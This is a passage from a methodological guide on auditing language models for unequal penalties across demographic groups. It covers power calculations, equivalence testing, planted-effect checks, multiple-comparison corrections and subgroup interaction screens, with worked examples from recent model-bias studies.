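| Minimum detectable effect | | 0.157 | 0.095 |

The broad design meets the target with only 50% more prompts than the small one. Running the small design ten times would take 64,000 prompts and lower its minimum detectable effect only to 0.148, even if all the remaining variation were random. Because pilot estimates are rough, the auditor should repeat the calculation with larger standard deviations before choosing a design. Testing several mismatches also requires a larger sample, because the auditor has to correct for the number of tests.

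For past decisions, the auditor cannot choose the cells and has to start from the records. Say 20% of candidates belong to group B, 30% of each group lack the skill, σ is 1 point and the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.3 points. The formula gives:

N = 7.84 / (0.3² × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 2,600

Only about 156 of these candidates would be in group B and lack the skill. If the skill records are wrong for 10% of candidates in each direction, the required sample rises to about 4,300. If λ varies between employers or jobs, clustering would raise it further.

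With only 1,000 accurate records, the minimum detectable effect would be 0.48 points, so the auditor would know before running the regression that it could easily miss a difference of 0.3. As Aguinis and colleagues explain, calculating power afterwards from the estimated λ would add nothing, because that figure follows directly from the p-value. The confidence interval shows which differences are consistent with the data.

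## Tests with planted effects, many comparisons and null results

When an audit finds no significant difference between two groups' penalties, either the penalties are nearly equal or the audit was too imprecise to detect the difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner say in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that reporting such a result as "no difference" is one of the most widespread misreadings in science.

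Hoffmann and colleagues mistakenly write in an appendix that the penalty is the same in both groups if λ is not significantly different from zero. If a missing skill lowers group A's scores by 2.0 points and λ is −0.3 with a standard error of 0.4, λ is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to +0.5. Group B's penalty could therefore be anything from 1.5 to 3.1 points.

*Determining Negligible Associations in Regression* (Alter and Counsell, 2023) reports that psychologists often draw the same conclusion from regression coefficients. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds the problem in comparisons of language models, where a non-significant difference often means only that the sample was too small.

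### How to show that penalties are nearly equal

No sample can prove that λ is exactly zero, but an *equivalence test* can assess whether λ is closer to zero than a *margin*, the smallest difference that would matter. If the margin is 0.10 points, the auditor tests whether λ is above −0.10 and whether it is below +0.10, each at the 5% level. If both results are significant, the auditor treats the penalties as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.64 standard errors to either side of the estimate of λ, lies between −0.10 and +0.10.

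*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) adds a test for differences larger than the margin. The auditor reports such a difference if the 95% interval lies entirely below −0.10 or above +0.10. This test needs the wider interval because chance could push the estimate too far in either direction, so the test splits the 5% risk equally between the two. If neither interval meets its condition, the result is inconclusive.

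With a margin of 0.10 points, the verdicts look like this:

| λ | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.05 | −0.33 to −0.17 | −0.35 to −0.15 | Difference |
| −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.08 to +0.02 | −0.09 to +0.03 | Equivalence |
| −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.19 to +0.13 | −0.23 to +0.17 | Undecided |
| −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 to −0.07 | −0.25 to −0.05 | Undecided |
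| −0.07 | 0.015 | −0.09 to −0.05 | −0.10 to −0.04 | Equivalence |

Two of the audits have the same λ of −0.03, but only the more precise one supports a claim of equal penalties. The λ of −0.15 is significantly different from zero, but the true difference could still be smaller than the margin. The λ of −0.07 is also significantly different from zero, but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, contains real examples of this last case. Four models had significantly different accuracy in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 percentage points, against a margin of 10.

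The Gemini freelance audit may be another example. Its largest interaction for Arabic names was +0.071 points. If λ varies between project briefs as much as the earlier power calculation assumed, the standard error is about 0.0125 and the 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.09. The penalties are then equivalent for these names and similar briefs if the margin is 0.10, but the result is inconclusive if the margin is 0.05. On the same assumption, any non-significant λ in that audit would lie within 0.05 points of zero, so the sentence in the appendix is wrong in general but would do little harm there.

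Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a difference as large as the margin. If λ is zero, the margin has to be about 2.9 standard errors for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The broad design in the earlier worked plan just meets this requirement for a margin of 0.10. If the true λ were 0.05, that chance would fall to about 43%.

### Choosing the margin

The auditor has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because any interval fits inside a wide enough margin. Isager and Fitzgerald call this the hardest part of the procedure. They advise against general-purpose definitions of a "small" effect and suggest starting instead from sources such as surveys of experts and of the people affected.

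*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points, so readers can apply their own standard.

Neither reason would be enough in a hiring audit. An unequal penalty always falls on the same group, so it doesn't even out over many candidates as disagreement between raters tends to. *NOLLI*'s margin of 10 percentage points suits its puzzles but would be far too wide for a hiring audit, because the gap of 2.12 points between White-sounding and Black-sounding names in GPT-3.5-turbo would count as equivalence.

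A better approach is to work back from decisions. Suppose a quarter of the group B candidates without the skill have scores within half a point of the employer's cutoff, spread evenly on both sides. An extra penalty of 0.10 points would then push about 2.5% of all group B candidates without the skill below the cutoff. The people responsible for the audit can judge more easily whether that percentage is tolerable than whether a 0.10-point penalty is.

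### An interaction that stayed undecided

Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose as their main test whether the gap between Black and White names in hiring reverses when models rank candidates side by side instead of rating them one at a time. The interaction between group and format was +0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17. The interval includes a reversal as large as the one reported earlier for charitable aid, so the test does not show whether the hiring gap reverses.

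The audit sent 40,726 requests to five models, but only about 3,150 of them are relevant to this test. The rest covered lending, medical triage, other question formats and checks.

The interaction also concerns the format of the question. It measures whether switching from ranking to rating helps candidates with Black names more than those with White names, not whether the model penalises one group more for a mismatch such as a missing skill.

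Vohra and Ravikiran rely more on equivalence tests of the racial gap within each format. They set each format's margin at the largest gap the charity benchmark had reported for that format. The bound in the table is the end of the 90% interval further from zero, which must be smaller than the margin to show equivalence.

| Black–White gap in hiring | Margin | Bound | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, in points | 0.090 | 0.084 | 0.029 |
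| Ranking, first sample, in positions | 0.067 | 0.174 | 0.325 |
| Ranking, enlarged sample, in positions | 0.067 | 0.052 | 0.013 |

They added 12,000 candidate placements to the ranking sample after seeing the first estimate, which makes that result weaker than one from a fully planned test. They did not enlarge the ranking samples for lending and triage, where the tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions respectively, so gaps as large as the margin remain possible there.

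Passing these tests means that the gap is smaller than the published one, but it could still be harmful. The rating gap was +0.047 points in favour of Black names, with a 95% interval from +0.002 to +0.092, so it is barely significant on its own and not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The audit also produced the false alarm described earlier. The racial gap was −0.32 points under reworded instructions but fell to −0.01 on the same applications. Under the original wording, applications with Black names had already averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. In a rerun that gave every application the same number of names from each group, the estimated effect of the rewording was +0.01.

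### Planting a difference to see whether the audit finds it

A null result is more convincing if the same analysis finds a difference that the auditor has put there on purpose. Vohra and Ravikiran planted racial disparities of four sizes in their triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
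| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the size of the planted effect, so the analysis responds to real disparities. But it could not distinguish either of the two smallest planted effects from zero, and the published ranking gap of 0.067 lies between them. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge this and give more weight to the equivalence bounds.

The auditor can subtract a known amount from the scores of group B candidates who lack the skill and repeat the analysis. Recovering that amount proves little in an ordinary regression, because taking 0.10 points off each of those scores always changes λ by exactly −0.10, however noisy the data. The auditor learns more by planting the difference in many simulated samples and counting how often it is statistically significant. The auditor can also plant it before a step that might distort it, such as rounding scores or turning them into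 ranks.

### How many λs did the audit test?

An audit of ten mismatches, three pairs of groups and five models produces 150 λs. Even if every penalty were equal across groups, about seven or eight of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

Hoffmann and colleagues test each interaction at this level and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The features they list imply about 17 interactions for each comparison, or roughly 50 across gender, ethnicity and education. If all 50 were truly zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 92%. The largest interactions are probably too far from zero to be false positives, but some of the smallest could be.

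An auditor can limit false alarms in several ways. Suppose the auditor tests ten mismatches and gets the p-values 0.0020, 0.0054, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.040, 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. Six are below 0.05. The next table compares those six with the thresholds of two common corrections.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
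| 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.040 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

The *Holm* method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Here it keeps two results, while the older *Bonferroni* correction, which uses 0.05/10 for every p-value, would keep only one.

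The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/10, then keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values. Here it keeps five. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it keeps, which suits a first screen whose findings the auditor will retest. Holm limits the chance of any false alarm, so it is safer when the auditor plans to publish each result as a finding against the model.

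A joint test of all ten λs avoids the problem by producing a single p-value. If the estimates are independent, the p-value is about 0.00001 here, which is strong evidence that some penalties differ. But the joint test does not show which ones, so the auditor would still need one of the corrections to identify them.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can greatly reduce the number of significant interactions. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age and asked for film recommendations. In Llama-3-8B, hinting that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of racially stereotyped films by 0.26 for female users but only 0.10 for male users. That interaction remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only 12 did across all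 the main runs.

A non-significant λ does not show that the penalties are equal, whether it lost significance after correction for multiple comparisons or was never significant. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons was significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so they also needed equivalence tests.

Equivalence tests can also wrongly find penalties equivalent. An auditor who runs ten tests therefore needs to correct for multiple comparisons, unless the claim is that all ten penalties are equivalent, which already requires every test to pass. *NOLLI* applied Holm's correction to its equivalence tests of 12 models, and all 12 still passed.

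### Random slopes for many groups

With 15 nationalities, an auditor could compare 105 pairs of groups. Instead of testing every pair, the auditor can fit a regression with *random slopes*. The regression treats each group's penalty as the overall average plus a group-specific deviation, and estimates the standard deviation of those deviations. If that standard deviation is close to zero, the penalties barely vary across groups.

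The model also pulls each group's estimate towards the average, and pulls imprecise estimates further. Suppose the average penalty is 2.0 points, the standard deviation across groups is 0.3, and one group's own data give a penalty of 3.0 with a standard error of 0.4. The weight on the group's own data is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36, so its estimated penalty is 2.36 points. This makes a small group less likely to stand out by chance, but it can also hide a small group that the model under audit really does treat more harshly. Two or three groups give too little information to estimate the standard deviation across groups, so ordinary interaction terms work better in that case.

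*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) used a related approach to compare models' success at the same mathematics problems in 15 languages. It treated the pairings of model and language as random deviations instead of estimating a separate coefficient for each. It also included ordinary interactions, which showed that letting a model reason before answering narrows the gap between languages with little text on the web and those with a lot. The explanatory features accounted for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation specific to a pairing. An audit might similarly explain why some groups score lower overall without explaining why a particular shortfall lowers their scores more than other groups'.

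Random slopes can also show whether a result depends on a few models or profiles. When Vohra and Ravikiran added them, their main estimates changed by at most 0.004.

### Searching 738 subgroups for interactions

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested methods for finding interactions on data where they knew the right answer. They had three language models fill in questionnaires on personality, anxiety and depression for 10,000 invented Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. They then rebuilt the answers so that each attribute kept its own effect but no two attributes interacted. They made 150 such datasets, each with 738 subgroups defined by two attributes, such as poor working-class Hindus. Any subgroup that a method flagged was therefore a false alarm.

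Many audits flag a subgroup if it lies further from the overall average than either of its attributes does alone, but an ordinary group gap can meet this criterion. In the earlier example, the model takes half a point off everyone in group B and two points off everyone who lacks the skill. Group B then scores 0.25 points below the overall average, people without the skill score 1.0 below, and group B members without the skill score 1.25 below. The criterion would flag this last subgroup even though the penalty for lacking the skill is two points in both groups.

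The usual significance test does not fix this. It shuffles the identities among the invented people many times to estimate what chance alone would produce. But shuffling removes each attribute's own effect along with any interaction, so almost any subgroup in the real data looks unusual by comparison.

Rahul and colleagues' method, the Additive Intersectional Screen, removes only the interaction:

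1. Fit a regression with every attribute but no interaction terms. Each person's answers then split into a prediction and a residual.
2. Average the residuals in each subgroup. The further this average is from zero, the more the subgroup departs from the sum of its attributes' effects.
3. Create an artificial dataset by keeping each prediction, flipping the sign of each person's residuals at random, and adding the two back together. Refit the regression and measure every subgroup's departure again. Repeat this 2,000 times.
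4. Put the departures on a common scale, using each subgroup's own mean and standard deviation, because small subgroups vary more by chance.
5. Record the largest departure in each artificial dataset. Flag a real subgroup only if its departure exceeds 95% of these maximums.

Flipping the signs at random works because an interaction pushes all the residuals in a subgroup in the same direction. If 100 people each have a residual of −0.4, their average is −0.4, but after random flips it will usually be within 0.08 of zero. Using the largest departure in each dataset accounts for the search through all 738 subgroups, so no separate correction is needed.

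To measure how many real interactions each method finds, the researchers then planted some. These are the results for continuous answers:

| | False flags per dataset | Datasets with any false flag | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common criterion, shuffled identities | 66.1 | 100% | 48% |
| Common criterion, flipped residuals | 0.03 | 2.7% | 32% |
| New method | 0.09 | 8.7% | 84% |

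With shuffled identities, the common criterion found almost half of the planted interactions, but only 6% of its flags were correct. Flipping residuals fixed the false-alarm problem, and the criterion then found 32% of the planted interactions. The new method's false-alarm rate of 8.7% is above its 5% target, but in larger checks with 500 datasets per setting, the rate ranged from 2.6% to 7.0%.

The 84% comes from a test that favoured the new method, because the planted interactions copied a pattern between gender identity and sexual orientation that the method had already found in real answers. Rahul and colleagues say the comparison was unfair.

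Ordinary interaction regressions did nearly as well on the same test. With robust standard errors and a Bonferroni correction, they found 76% of the planted interactions and raised a false flag in 9.3% of datasets. With conventional standard errors, they raised one in 36% of datasets. When the researchers planted the whole interaction in a single questionnaire item, the robust regressions found 97% of the interactions and the new method found 53%, but about half of the regressions' flags were wrong.

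### Rounded answers create interactions

Real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create an interaction even when the underlying effects are additive. Suppose a person's underlying score is 2.2 and two attributes each add 0.2. Either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3.

The next table shows how often each method raised a false flag when applied to individual questionnaire items in data with no planted interactions.

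| | Continuous answers | Rounded answers |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 4.7% | 20.0% |
| Interaction regressions, robust standard errors | 3.3% | 99.3% |
| Interaction regressions, conventional standard errors | 100% | 100% |

The researchers ran two other published methods only on rounded answers, and these raised false flags in 73% and 97% of datasets. The second method gives each subgroup its own random deviation, which pulls estimates towards the average, but this did not prevent the false flags.

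The 20.0% excludes the subgroups in which rounding alone created an interaction large enough to detect, about three per dataset. Counting those as errors too, as the researchers originally planned, gives 40.0%. When they kept the rounded noise but made the average answers add up exactly, the false alarm rate fell back to 4.7%. So the test was working, and the extra flags came from interactions that exist in the rounded answers but not in the underlying scores.

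Language models also often give hiring scores as whole numbers, so a very precise audit may detect interactions that rounding has created. Rahul and colleagues recommend confirming individual flagged subgroups with a model for ordered labels.

### From pairs of identities to missing skills

Rahul and colleagues crossed identities with each other rather than with qualifications, so their results do not show how often hiring models penalise a missing skill unequally. Their method still applies, because a mismatch can replace one of the identities in the regression.

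To test ten mismatches, the auditor would first fit the regression without their ten interaction terms. After each round of sign flips, the auditor would fit the full regression and record the largest ratio of λ to its standard error. An observed λ would count as significant if its ratio exceeded 95% of those maximums.

Scores that share a brief or a profile need the same sign flip, since their residuals are related. This method is less reliable when there are few independent units. Rahul and colleagues flipped signs by the template that described each person's surroundings, which gave them only about 215 independent signs, and the false alarm rate ranged from 1.0% to 9.5%.

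Their audit of real answers also shows why an auditor should repeat a search on new data. Across 13 models with downloadable weights, the new method flagged 3.0% of subgroups on average, compared with 7.1% for the common criterion with shuffled identities. When the researchers drew 5,000 new people and reran five of the models, only about half of the flagged subgroups were flagged again.

Rare combinations need a more targeted test. The search found little evidence of interactions involving caste because those subgroups were small, so the researchers took the same invented people and changed caste, class, both or neither. They then found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. If few real candidates in a group lack a skill, an auditor can similarly take the same candidates and change the name, remove the skill, do both or do neither.

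Even interactions that reappear may change direction when the prompt is reworded. With the original wording, 10 of the 13 models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than expected from the effect of each label alone. Of the 12 models tested on two rewordings, 5 did so under one and 1 under the other. An auditor should recheck the sign of λ with reworded prompts before reporting which group receives the heavier penalty.
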